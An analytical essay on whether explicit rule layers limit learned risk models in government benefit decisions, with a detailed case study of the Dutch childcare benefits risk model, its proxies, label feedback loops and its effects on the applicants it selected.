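# Do explicit rule layers constrain learned models in administrative decisions?

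## What a rule layer is and what it would mean for it to constrain a model

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return an official examines and who has to pay money back. Some of that software is a learned model, a program whose scoring formula is derived from past cases rather than written by a person. Agencies often combine such a model with a rule layer, which is a set of conditions written by people, such as an income limit, a cut-off score, a ban on certain data or a requirement that an official sign. The layer can run before, alongside or after the model. It is attractive as a safeguard because lawyers can read the conditions and legislators can change them. Whether it limits the model's effect on a person depends on the details of the rules and how they are combined with the model.

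### Models, scores and rule engines

A learned model starts from records whose outcomes are already known. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, describe the usual method. Developers pair each record with the correct answer, and the program learns a mapping from records to answers, which it then applies to new records. Fraud detection is one of the Commission's examples. The recorded outcome of a past case is its label. A benefits office might label a claim "incorrect" because an official once corrected it. A model trained on such labels will find claims that resemble the corrected ones, which are not necessarily the claims that are wrong. If officials seldom examined some kinds of claim, or corrected some by mistake, the model learns from those gaps and mistakes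 too.

A learned model usually produces a risk score, a number that ranks cases by their estimated chance of error or fraud. CAF, France's network of family benefits funds, uses one to help choose which households' files to check. According to CAF's *Note explicative datamining*, the score helps inspectors find households likely to have received large overpayments; other files are checked because a computer system, a case worker or an outside partner has flagged an inconsistency. CAF (2025) compared a newer 17-variable model with the 2018 model partly by the share of checked files with overpayments of at least €600 over six months. That measure does not count the people a model finds who receive too little. A high score therefore means that a household resembles others that CAF overpaid, and it is not evidence of dishonesty.

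A rule engine, by contrast, applies encoded legal or policy rules to the facts of a case and needs no past cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. The Ombudsman wants legislation to authorise every encoded rule, and suggests tagging each one with the relevant section of the Act. Agencies may also need to keep old versions of the rules working so that they can decide backdated claims under the law that applied at the time.

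*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five types. Hand-coded systems use decision rules written by people, as in Florida's and Texas's benefit eligibility platforms. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still inspect the result. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect. Black-box systems learn formulas that are hard even for experts to inspect. The last two types are general-purpose systems, such as large language models adapted to many tasks, and agentic systems, which pursue goals over a series of steps.

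The first two types are easy to confuse because their rules can look alike on paper. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) extracted short if-then rules from decision trees to detect financial fraud, and these rules outperformed ones that experts had tuned by hand. The conditions in a RIFF rule come from the data, not from anyone's decision that they ought to matter, so the typology classes the system as glass-box, a learned model in the form of rules.

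Many real systems mix the types. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a black-box model inside a hand-coded decision system. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls the combination of learned models and fixed rules the most common architecture for risk decisions in production. The Dutch childcare benefits system combined fixed rules with a learned risk model, while Australia's Robodebt scheme was entirely hand-coded. The label "AI" doesn't reliably distinguish the types, because the European Commission applies it to some expert systems, which reason from encoded human knowledge, but not to software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Rystrøm and colleagues also coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 50 gave too little detail to tell what type of system they had studied.

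### Selection and determination

Selection is the choice of which cases someone will examine, and determination is the decision that sets a person's entitlement, debt or penalty. Risk scores are usually used for selection. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority and the benefits service use automated tools to pick out returns and applications for an official to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addressed the legal status of these tools in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). A later Dutch study of such tools across government, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, summarises the authority's view that an automated selection is not by itself an automated decision.

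Selecting a person for checking does seem separate from deciding on their payment, since someone the model selects may face a request for documents and a delay, and then keep every euro. But the two steps can merge without anyone announcing it. The European Commission observes that a recommendation becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. If an office stops payment whenever a file enters the queue for checking, selection already determines that the person goes unpaid during the check, whatever the step is called in the procedure manual.

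### Where a rule can stand

An office that scores housing support claims for risk first decides which data the model may use. The model CAF has used since the start of 2026 leaves out the most sensitive or contestable variables, and anyone can read its source code online. A limit like this prevents the model from using a characteristic directly, but not from using a proxy, which is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a forbidden one. In the working-group minutes that CAF (2025) published, the ethics group noted that the designers had dropped almost all directly discriminatory variables at the outset, but that several of the remaining ones reflect a household's economic situation. The group thought this was unavoidable because so many benefits depend on income. The only alternative it saw was to pick files at random, which would mean giving up the model.

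Eligibility tests also run before the model. They limit it by screening out some applicants, such as those who live outside the district. These tests can also do harm without a model. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously out of work for more than six months. The rule is fully legible, but it may still discriminate against women on maternity leave.

A threshold turns a model's score into an action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a transaction that scores 0.72 and passes because review begins at 0.75. The threshold is a rule because someone chose it and wrote it down, but it uses only the score. If the model scores a fraudulent transaction too low, the transaction passes without review. Moving the threshold changes how many cases go to review but not how the model ranks them.

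An office may then apply exclusions, which take people off the list after scoring, for example because it examined them last year or because they are in hospital. An exclusion can remove even a person with a very high score, but only if whoever wrote the exclusions thought of that person's situation.

In the final legal test, a rule engine or an official works out the entitlement from the evidence. The score should have no influence by then, since the evidence either supports the payment or does not. Much of the hope people place in rule layers rests on this step, so the evidence it uses matters a great deal.

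The last kind of rule requires human sign-off. In *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, the machine may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". It ranks households, and a person judges and can veto. This blocks automated refusal, but the score still sets the order of the queue (though people set some of the weights behind it), and when supplies are short that order can determine who gets aid. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out what happens when public services serve the highest-ranked category first. Everyone above the category where the budget runs out gets the service, and everyone below it gets nothing, even though nobody has rejected them.

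### The action as a function of case and score

A paper on payment fraud supplies a compact notation for all this. Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, describe the systems that their company, Feedzai, runs for online merchants. Software first turns the raw transaction into a list of features, x, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour. The model turns x into a score, ŷ, between 0 and 1, which is typically the estimated probability of fraud. The rule system is then a function

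f(x, ŷ)

whose value is one of three actions: accept the transaction, decline it, or alert a human analyst. Each rule has a condition, an action and a priority. Several rules may fire on one transaction, in which case the active rule with the highest priority settles the action.

Whether a rule constrains the model depends on its priority as much as its content. Suppose one rule accepts any transaction with a score ŷ below 0.5, and another declines any transaction from a blacklisted email address. Both rules apply to a blacklisted customer with a score of 0.3. The system declines the transaction only if the blacklist rule ranks higher. Otherwise it accepts the transaction, and the blacklist rule has no effect on that customer even though it is still in the system.

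Aparício and colleagues searched for smaller sets of the merchants' active rules that performed about as well as the full set. For one merchant, they could remove about half of 193 rules (the paper's appendix gives the total as 198) and keep at least 95% of the original recall, the share of fraud that the system catches. For a second merchant, they could remove about 80% of the rules while keeping false alarms low. With every optional rule off, the system missed its recall target, so some of those rules were needed. These 2020 results are based on past transactions, and the team did not try the smaller sets in live use.

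Part of the explanation is that rules overlap. Pande and Zeng (2026), in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, point out that two rules that are each strong alone may match many of the same transactions, so the second adds little. They also show that a set of rules can easily look better than it is. In simulations where the population did not change, they picked the rule set that looked best on 1,500 test records. On average, about a fifth of the sets they put into use then missed their performance target on fresh data. With 150,000 test records, the figure fell to 4.5%.

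So the number of rules around a model is weak evidence of how much they constrain it. But the ARMS result does not carry over directly to public law. Recall is calculated over all transactions, so a rule that protects a few unusual people barely affects it. Although a merchant can reasonably drop such a rule, a benefits office cannot drop a statutory exemption just because it rarely applies.

### Constraint, and three tests for it

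The notation makes it possible to say what constraint would be. Take one person's case, with its true facts, and let L be the set of outcomes that the law allows in that case. The rule layer constrains the model in that case if

f(x, ŷ) is in L for every ŷ from 0 to 1.

The rules constrain the model if, for a person whose circumstances stay fixed, every possible score leads to a lawful outcome. The score may still affect which lawful outcome the person gets. For example, a high score might lead an official to telephone before paying the full amount. If the law permits the call, payment with the call and payment without it both lie in L. But suppose a rule suspends payment for scores above 0.9, while the law allows suspension only when documents are missing. A claimant with complete papers and a score of 0.93 would then lose the money unlawfully, even though the rule is explicit and readable.

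Under this definition, L depends on the actual facts, but f depends on x, the facts as the office has recorded them. If the record is wrong, the rules can produce an unlawful outcome whatever score the model gives, and a system with no model can fail in the same way.

Three tests help to show whether a layer meets the standard. The first is coverage, meaning whether any rule checks for the kind of error that is occurring. A residence check, for example, cannot detect a mistaken income figure. A layer can also lose coverage when the law changes. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) presents this as a case where the law changed and the system did not. A rule that does not take circumstances into account cannot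 catch an error about them, even if it runs reliably.

A rule's independence from the model depends on where the rule gets its facts. In the ARMS design, the rules use the same features x as the model, plus the model's score, so a wrong entry in x can cause errors in both. A rule that compares income with a limit can't check the income field if it takes its figure from that field. An employer's payslip would provide that check. Independence also depends on the kind of error, since a rule that uses the same record can still catch a mistake in the arithmetic.

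Labels raise the same problem over a longer period. One of the merchants had about fourteen times as many automatically declined transactions as confirmed frauds, and analysts had checked few of the declines. Aparício and colleagues warned that training on such declines creates a feedback loop, so they excluded them. A benefits office creates the same loop if it records its automated corrections as "incorrect" claims and trains the next model on them.

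Authority is the power to stop or reverse an outcome before it does harm, and being named as responsible for a decision does not by itself give someone that power. *Automated decision making* (2025), by Australia's federal legislative drafters at the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, explains that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate a person who bears ultimate responsibility, usually by providing that the decision is "taken to be made" by that person. The person may be a minister or department head, who need not have reviewed the case. Some laws also let someone substitute a new decision for the automated one, an arrangement discussed in the office's *Automated decision making* (2026). This gives that person the power to reverse the outcome, but whether the reversal comes before the harm depends on who notices the error and when.

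A rule that fails one of these tests may still be worth having. The danger is that people will trust it to prevent errors that it does not prevent.

### Why a better final test can leave a disparity untouched

The case-by-case definition misses one kind of wrong, which lies in the pattern of selection rather than in any single file. In an invented example, an office has 100,000 applicants, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. The model selects 500 people from each group for examination. The final test then wrongly corrects 20% of the people examined, cutting a payment that was right. For simplicity, the example assumes that the final test has the same error rate for both groups and that nobody outside the selection suffers a wrongful correction.

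| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Examined | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly corrected at a 20% error rate | 100 (1.25 per 1,000 applicants) | 100 (5 per 1,000 applicants) |
| Wrongly corrected at a 10% error rate | 50 (0.625 per 1,000 applicants) | 50 (2.5 per 1,000 applicants) |

Both groups have the same number of wrongful corrections, but the rate per person is four times as high in group B as in group A. If the office improved its final test and halved the error rate, the number of people harmed would fall from 200 to 100, but the ratio between the groups' rates would still be four.

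Harm per head is the share of a group that the model selects, s, multiplied by the error rate of the final test, e. The ratio of harm between the groups is (s_B × e) / (s_A × e). Since e cancels, this is the ratio of their selection rates, 2.5% to 0.625%. The office could instead keep the faulty test and divide its 1,000 examinations in proportion to population, with 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Both groups would then have 2 wrongful corrections per 1,000 applicants, but the total number of people harmed would still be 200.

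Which of the two improvements matters more depends on what one measures. Moon and Guha find that, when services are scarce, the absolute gap between two groups and the ratio between them do not always change together. In one example, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive a service, and a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each. The gap stays at 39 points while the ratio drops from about 40 to about 20. In the invented office, the better final test halves the gap but leaves the ratio unchanged. An official who reports only the gap, or only the total, could truthfully announce progress to people in group B whose relative position had not changed.

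Real systems will break both assumptions. If the final test is less accurate for group B, the disparity grows. With error rates of 10% for A and 20% for B, the ratio rises from four to eight. If people outside the selection also suffer wrongful corrections, at 1 per 1,000 in both groups, the original ratio falls to about 2.7, because people in both groups now face some risk even when they aren't selected. The final test could remove the disparity by itself only if its error rate for group B were a quarter of its rate for group A, which no one would expect of a test that applies the same rules to everybody.

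## Dutch childcare benefits: how the rules and the risk model fitted together

The Netherlands reimburses part of what working or studying parents spend on childcare. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, pays the money in advance, based on parents' expected income and childcare use, and settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 to 2019 it ran applications through both a rule engine and a learned model. Amnesty International recounted in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud and made families repay large sums over small mistakes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

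The model was only one part of that scandal, and few people outside the office knew how it worked. After Amnesty's report, a member of parliament asked the government to publish the model. The government replied on 26 November 2021 with *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the junior finance minister. The ministry said it could not turn the software into a readable document, so it described the monthly process and attached more than seventy working papers.

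### One application in the monthly run

A hypothetical applicant illustrates the order of the steps. She is a single parent on a low income who already receives childcare benefit, and in March she reports that her child will spend more hours in childcare.

Her change first goes into TVS (Toeslagen Verstrekkingen Systeem, roughly "benefits payment system"), the office's rule engine. TVS compares facts such as income, household and hours of care with the legal conditions. Once a month it drafts a decision with her total benefit for the year, compares that total with the previous one and prepares a new payment. More hours mean a higher total, so the draft gives her an increase.

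Before the draft took effect, Toeslagen loaded it into the risk classification model, together with extra data such as the number of people registered at her address. The model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

Toeslagen then selected the files with the highest scores for a manual check. There was no fixed cut-off, because the number of files checked depended on how many officials were free that month. Suppose the parent's score is 0.6. An official might check her file in a well-staffed month, but TVS might pay her without a check in a thinly staffed one, even if her circumstances and score stayed the same. In Ministerie van Financiën's second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, the minister acknowledged that one can tell little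 about the chance of selection from an individual score, because selection also depends on everyone else's scores. The action therefore depended on the other applicants and staffing as well as on x and ŷ, whereas in the payment fraud systems it depended only on x and ŷ.

An automatic filter then removed applications in which nothing had changed, applications that Toeslagen had recently checked and applications with a pending objection. These exclusions were binding, but they were meant to keep the check from interfering with other procedures, such as the handling of complaints, and none of them tested whether the model had ranked anyone correctly.

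If the parent was still on the list, her existing payments continued but the increase was put on hold. A new applicant on the list received nothing until the check was over, which took a month and sometimes several, so selection alone delayed the money. The ministry conceded that this could put people in financial difficulty.

Finally, an official tested the application against the legal conditions. According to the November letter, officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. The accountancy firm PwC later interviewed 56 employees. Its *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) reports that officials could not see the score but did know that the cases they received had high ones. They could approve an application without investigating if they thought the risk was low. However, several employees indicated that officials may have searched the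 documents with extra care to confirm the high score.

Keeping the reason from officials also made cases harder to resolve. An official who doesn't know that a long distance between home and nursery raised the score can't check whether the distance has an innocent explanation or tell the parent what to clear up. In a 2021 pilot on 500 rent benefit applications, Toeslagen instead told officials why each case was on the list, and the officials told the applicants. Staff chose the warning signs from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and gave them no learned weights.

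### Why only two benefits had a model

Toeslagen pays four benefits but built the model for only two of them, rent and childcare. According to Ministerie van Financiën, the other two, health insurance and child-related income support, did not need a model because TVS could adequately test the facts that determine entitlement. Periodic checks, for example on whether people had health insurance, covered the rest.

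The difference probably lies in where the facts come from. The government's Algorithm Register entry *Calculate childcare allowance*, last changed in 2025, describes rules in use since November 2011 that take the family's details, estimated income, type of care, hours and hourly rate as inputs. According to the register, the equivalent calculation for child-related support uses data from the Social Insurance Bank, a separate agency. For childcare, independent evidence such as nurseries' annual statements becomes available mainly after the year ends, when, according to PwC, Toeslagen uses it for the final settlement. In March, for example, TVS can correctly multiply the hours by the rate even if no one has established that the child attends for those hours.

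TVS was therefore a poor check on the model. Toeslagen used the model for benefits whose facts TVS couldn't adequately test. TVS also ran first, and its draft was the model's input. If the parent had typed 140 hours instead of 104, TVS would have put the error into the draft and the model would have scored the wrong figure. If the model gave a correct application a high score, TVS had no rule for dealing with that. In terms of the three tests, TVS covered errors in arithmetic and in applying the law to the recorded facts, but it did not cover false or missing facts and had no independent source with which to correct them.

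PwC found other written rules running beside the model in the same software. One group, called "hard stoppers", selected applications from people who probably weren't entitled to the benefit, such as childcare claims for children over 14 or rent claims without a valid address. Another selected applicants unknown to the tax authority, whom Toeslagen could ask to come to a counter in person. A third, the "high benefit, high risk" rule, selected unusually large claims. All of these rules sent more people to the same kind of check, and none could remove anyone from the model's list. They also used the same prepared data as the model, so any faults in the preparation affected them too.

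### How Toeslagen trained the model

Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), a data protection impact assessment, contains the fullest technical description of the risk model. The ministry adopted it in March 2021, eight months after Toeslagen shut the model down for failing to meet data protection law.

Staff first held brainstorming sessions, where they drew on their experience of past checks to propose indicators, facts that might help separate correct applications from incorrect ones. Analysts then assembled past applications with known outcomes and reconstructed the data as it had stood at the time, which they called "time travel". From these examples, the software calculated which indicators predicted an error, what cut-off values to use and how much weight each indicator should have. The resulting scorecard gave each application points for each indicator,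 and the total was its risk score.

Staff might suggest the distance between home and nursery as an indicator, and the software would find that errors became more common beyond, say, 10 kilometres. Some values lowered the score because they were typical of correct applications. The model also combined indicators. It linked the number of residents to the number of children, for example, because two people registered at one address could be a parent and child, as is ordinary for childcare benefit, or two adults without a child, which would be unusual. The Ministerie van Financiën stressed that these were all correlations and that nobody had established causes beforehand.

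The risk model often gave a lot of weight to the parent's own contribution to the childcare bill. Officials had found more errors among parents whose contribution was small. But the statutory benefit formula makes the contribution small for poor families. According to Amnesty, the state reimburses up to 96% of the costs of parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes, so the first group pays as little as 4% of the bill and the second about 67%. The statute thus made the contribution a proxy for income, and a model that treated a small contribution as a warning sign was to a large extent treating low income as one.

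### How a missing paper became a training example

How officials read the law determined what counted as an error. Until October 2019, Toeslagen applied the law strictly. If an official found that some information was missing, or that a parent had not paid a small part of the contribution, the office treated the entire application as unjustified and stopped the benefit, demanded repayment, or both.

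In an invented example, the March applicant's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state covers €9,600 and she owes the nursery the remaining €400, but she pays only €300. On the strict reading, she loses the entire €9,600 because she underpaid by €100.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, Toeslagen wrongly corrected benefits when applicants did not send documents and when the office failed to record documents they had sent. The ministry also mentions lost evidence. A lost payslip is not evidence that a parent doesn't work, but the case could still end as "incorrect".

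That outcome then went back into the model. Toeslagen used the applications that officials had checked after selection as new training examples. The impact assessment lists five internal sources of examples and notes that staff had written business rules for each one, defining when a past case counted as right or wrong. The loop could run like this:

1. The model gives the parent a high score, and an official asks her for documents.
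2. A paper is missing, or €100 of her contribution is unpaid, and the official rejects the whole application.
3. A written rule converts that result into the label "wrong".
4. At the next retraining, the traits she shares with other people who failed the same test gain weight.
5. Applicants with those traits score higher and face the same strict test.

This can happen without the model malfunctioning. It can predict quite accurately who will fail the test, even though the test is a bad measure of who is claiming too much. The model's apparent success is also hard to interpret, because officials reduced or stopped about two thirds of the selected benefits by applying the same standard that had produced the labels.

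The ministry's letters give no figure for how many labels arose from missing papers or small shortfalls, but it was probably more than a handful. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis of the cases selected from 2014 to 2019, reports that recipients sent no documents in response to about 43% of the letters asking for evidence.

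Toeslagen added some randomly chosen applications to the training set, the standard remedy when a model is trained only on the kinds of case it has already selected. This helps correct for who gets examined, but it doesn't change the standard that the examiner applies.

Part of the difference the model found between high-scoring and low-scoring applicants may also have come from the way officials checked them. One of the five sources was called GreenLane, which is also the name of a pilot that PwC describes. In that pilot, officials checked samples of low-scoring applications without asking the applicants or anyone else for information. If the GreenLane training examples came from those samples, only high-scoring applicants could have failed for not answering a letter, because nobody had written to the low-scoring ones.

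The earliest labels were questionable as well. In 2013 Toeslagen trained the model partly on checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of FSV, its fraud-signal register. Later it also used results from people on a watch list. For a long period, every application or change these people submitted went to an official. The impact assessment describes the watch list as a list of proven fraud cases. Nine months after the assessment, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that it was unclear why staff had put some people from the register on the list and not others.

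### Citizenship and the age of a citizen number

One of the original indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants without Dutch nationality got a no, which raised their score, while dual nationals with Dutch nationality counted as a yes. Staff included the indicator partly because of a 2013 fraud case in which a criminal group registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Another reason was that, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

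The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) went further in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). It examined only childcare benefit and found the indicator both unlawful and discriminatory, because Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data and nothing objectively justified the distinction. The entitlement rules do give the office a reason to hold some of this information, since a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. That reason did not extend to scoring people's risk of error. The authority also recorded that the tax service denied in July 2017 that it used nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen withdrew that answer in April 2019 as incorrect or incomplete. Computable, a Dutch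 technology news site, reported that the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 over the handling of nationality data.

Some of the discrimination happened without any model. Amnesty describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to search a database for every applicant with that nationality and investigate all 6,047 of them.

Toeslagen removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the indicator had lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, perhaps because the office had improved its help in other languages. That may be right, but the ministry also wrote in its December letter that a new indicator could make an older one irrelevant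 to the calculation. The citizenship indicator may therefore have lost its weight because other data now carried the same information, even if the difference between the two groups remained.

The model did contain such data. "Age of citizen number" measured how long ago the government had activated a person's identification number. For someone born in the Netherlands that is roughly a lifetime, and for a recent immigrant it may be a year or two. According to the impact assessment, the indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the country. The ministry did not draw parliament's attention to the link with nationality until its letter of 21 April 2022 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). A ban on the citizenship field alone would have left this indicator in place.

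An analysis attached to that letter, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), compares the people officials checked after selection with everyone receiving the benefit. Its figures combine one mid-year run for each year from 2015 to 2019.

| | Selected group | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare: without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Childcare: with a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Childcare: applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
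| Childcare: median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |
| Rent: without Dutch nationality | 31% | 7% |
| Rent: average household income | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Rent: median age of citizen number | 2 years | 22 years |

These shares imply that, for both benefits, people without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be selected as Dutch citizens. Among childcare recipients, single parents were about twenty times as likely to be selected as parents with a partner. The ratios do not isolate the effect of any one trait, since the same people often had several. Proxies could also produce patterns that nobody had built in. The model had no indicator for place of residence, yet people in the four largest cities had 30.8% of the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019, compared with 12.5% of the other scores.

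The ministry offered a partly demographic explanation, that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This could justify checking them first if the aim was to prevent large debts. But it fits the model less well, because the score estimated the chance of an error, not its size. It also does not account for an indicator that raised the scores of people without Dutch nationality. The ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias.

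Its other defence was that lacking Dutch nationality could never by itself lead to selection. According to the analysis, most selected people would probably have stayed in the top group if one of their traits had been different. This inference rests on differences between group averages, which can't show what would have happened to a particular person. When an office selects the top few thousand scores, someone is always just above the cutoff, and a single indicator can decide whether that person is selected even if it adds little to the total score.

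### Uses of the score that parliament had not heard about

The filter and the official's legal test were part of the monthly run. In December 2021 the Ministry of Finance told parliament that Toeslagen had not used the model in its investigations of suspected organised fraud, which typically examined all the parents using one childcare provider. Four months later it corrected this, saying that a screening team had added risk scores to the assessments that helped decide whether to open such investigations. Toeslagen had also used scores to choose addresses for joint neighbourhood inspections with municipalities and other agencies, and in its own inquiries into a terrorist financing case.

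PwC found scores in 41 of the 79 screening reports it could locate, and in three reports the scores helped determine the advice to investigate. Toeslagen put forward 107 addresses for ten neighbourhood projects at least partly because of the score, including 56 for which it was the only reason. Eleven of the 107 addresses led to a change in someone's benefit. How widely the scores were used remains unknown, because staff also shared them within the office on request without recording it.

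These numbers are small compared with the roughly 92,000 cases that went to officials through the monthly run. But these other uses treated a score made for ranking one month's drafts as a fact about a person or an address, without the safeguards of the monthly run. Toeslagen kept using scores from late 2019 until mid-July 2020, months after the last run, when a family's income, household and hours of care could all have changed.

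### Whether the model decided anything

Ministerie van Financiën maintained that officials always made the decisions about entitlement and that the model made none automatically. This is accurate for selected applications, but TVS issued the decisions on all the others without an official looking at them. According to the impact assessment, the office aimed to handle 95% of applications and changes fully automatically. The score therefore determined whether a person or the rule engine would decide, and whether the money would arrive on time.

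Amnesty International regards the system as racial profiling by a self-learning black box. The government objected that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied, convincingly, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model does not distinguish among foreigners. Amnesty's technical description needs some qualification. Amnesty defines a self-learning algorithm as one that changes independently, but the impact assessment shows that staff chose the indicators and supplied the examples, and that the model did not change without new examples. Analysts could also read the indicators and weights in the scorecard. Officials and parents could not see them, so the opacity they faced was at least partly the office's choice.

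The definition of constraint gives a more exact answer than either side's wording. Take two parents with identical circumstances, each of whom has paid the nursery in full and can prove it. One has a low score, and TVS pays the benefit as drafted. The other has a high score and sends in the proof, but the office loses it and an official stops the benefit. The law allows only the first outcome, and the second came about because of the score. If a parent really was €100 short, stopping the benefit was lawful only under a reading of the law that the ministry now considers too strict, but the score still determined who faced that reading during the year. The ministry wrote in its December letter that people whom the model had ranked as most likely to be wrong had a greater chance of a large correction because of the strictness of the check that followed.

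## Dutch childcare benefits: what happened to the people selected

Between 2014 and 2019 the risk model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people for officials to check. About 67,000 were for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases, with similar shares for both benefits. According to Ministerie van Financiën (2023), they also raised the benefit in nearly 6,000 cases, so the check sometimes helped people who had claimed too little. Applicants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 appeals.

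### Why the share of corrections does not prove accuracy

The model's 60 to 70% success rate includes cases where officials cut benefits over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Other cuts were plainly right, such as the ministry's example of a rent claim for a home that doesn't qualify for the benefit. The percentage doesn't separate the two kinds of cut.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study that Toeslagen published in December 2024, sampled 100 childcare files in which the model had picked the application and an official had then stopped the benefit. In 92 of them, the official had written to ask for documents. Two of those applicants replied in full and 88 did not. The rent files were similar, with seven full replies to 93 letters. So in most of these files, the benefit stopped after the applicant had not fully answered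 a letter. Some applicants may not have replied because they knew they had no right to the money. Others may have misunderstood the letter, or sent documents that the office then lost.

The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how many applications officials would have cut if they had applied the same strict test to a random sample. If they would have cut half, a model that led to cuts in 65% of the applications it selected would have been slightly better than random selection. If they would have cut only 10%, the model would have been good at predicting who would fail the test, though not necessarily who was claiming too much.

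Nobody can now settle the matter by rerunning the model. A parliamentary committee of inquiry tried to reconstruct how it worked but failed because the model, its inputs and the results of its runs were missing. In January 2025 two members of parliament asked for one last attempt. The government replied in DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025) that it very much doubted a new investigation would find anything.

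### Files from the model and files from a fixed rule

The December 2024 study examined the narrower question of whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them than when something else had. For childcare, the comparison group came from "high benefit, high risk", the written rule that sent unusually large claims to a manual check because Toeslagen assumed that larger benefits carried a larger risk of error. The rule was not trained on past cases, so the comparison gives some indication of how people would have fared if Toeslagen had used an explicit rule instead of a learned model.

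Toeslagen took 600 childcare files from each route, in six groups of 100. In the first five groups, officials had respectively stopped the benefit, cut it by at least 45%, cut it by less than 45%, left it unchanged, and raised it. The sixth group consisted of people whom the government later recognised as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. The 45% threshold was the average repayment demand. For each year, Toeslagen took the same number of files from both routes, because the guidelines for officials had changed over time. It decided beforehand which steps counted for or against the applicant. Staff who had never handled the model's cases then recorded each step in the files, and were asked not to judge the steps. A telephone call counted as favourable because it gave the applicant a chance to explain, and a missing reminder counted as unfavourable.

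| Childcare benefit | Picked by the model | Picked by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Official asked for documents by letter | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant did not fully reply | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Official sent those applicants a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official telephoned the applicant or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Official flagged the applicant for future manual handling | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
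| Applicant objected or asked for a revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Office upheld the objection or request | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |

Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them. Most of the counts support this. People picked by the fixed rule fared much worse on reminders. Officials reminded 7% of those in this group who had not fully replied, compared with 32% in the model's group.

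Officials stopped some applicants' benefits entirely, and among these applicants the advantage disappears. Of those who had sent incomplete replies, six of 88 in the model's group got a reminder, compared with six of 53 in the rule's group. The model's group got reminders more often only among people who kept at least part of their benefit. One possible reason is that reminders led people to send their papers in time to avoid losing everything, but the counts alone can't confirm that.

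The flag is the one measure on which the model's group clearly did worse. Once an official set it, every later change or new application from that person also went to manual handling, whatever score the model gave it. The flag therefore extended the effect of a selection well beyond the month in which the model made it. One purpose was to keep people from undoing the result of a check by submitting a new change. The written guidelines for both groups let officials decide when to use the flag.

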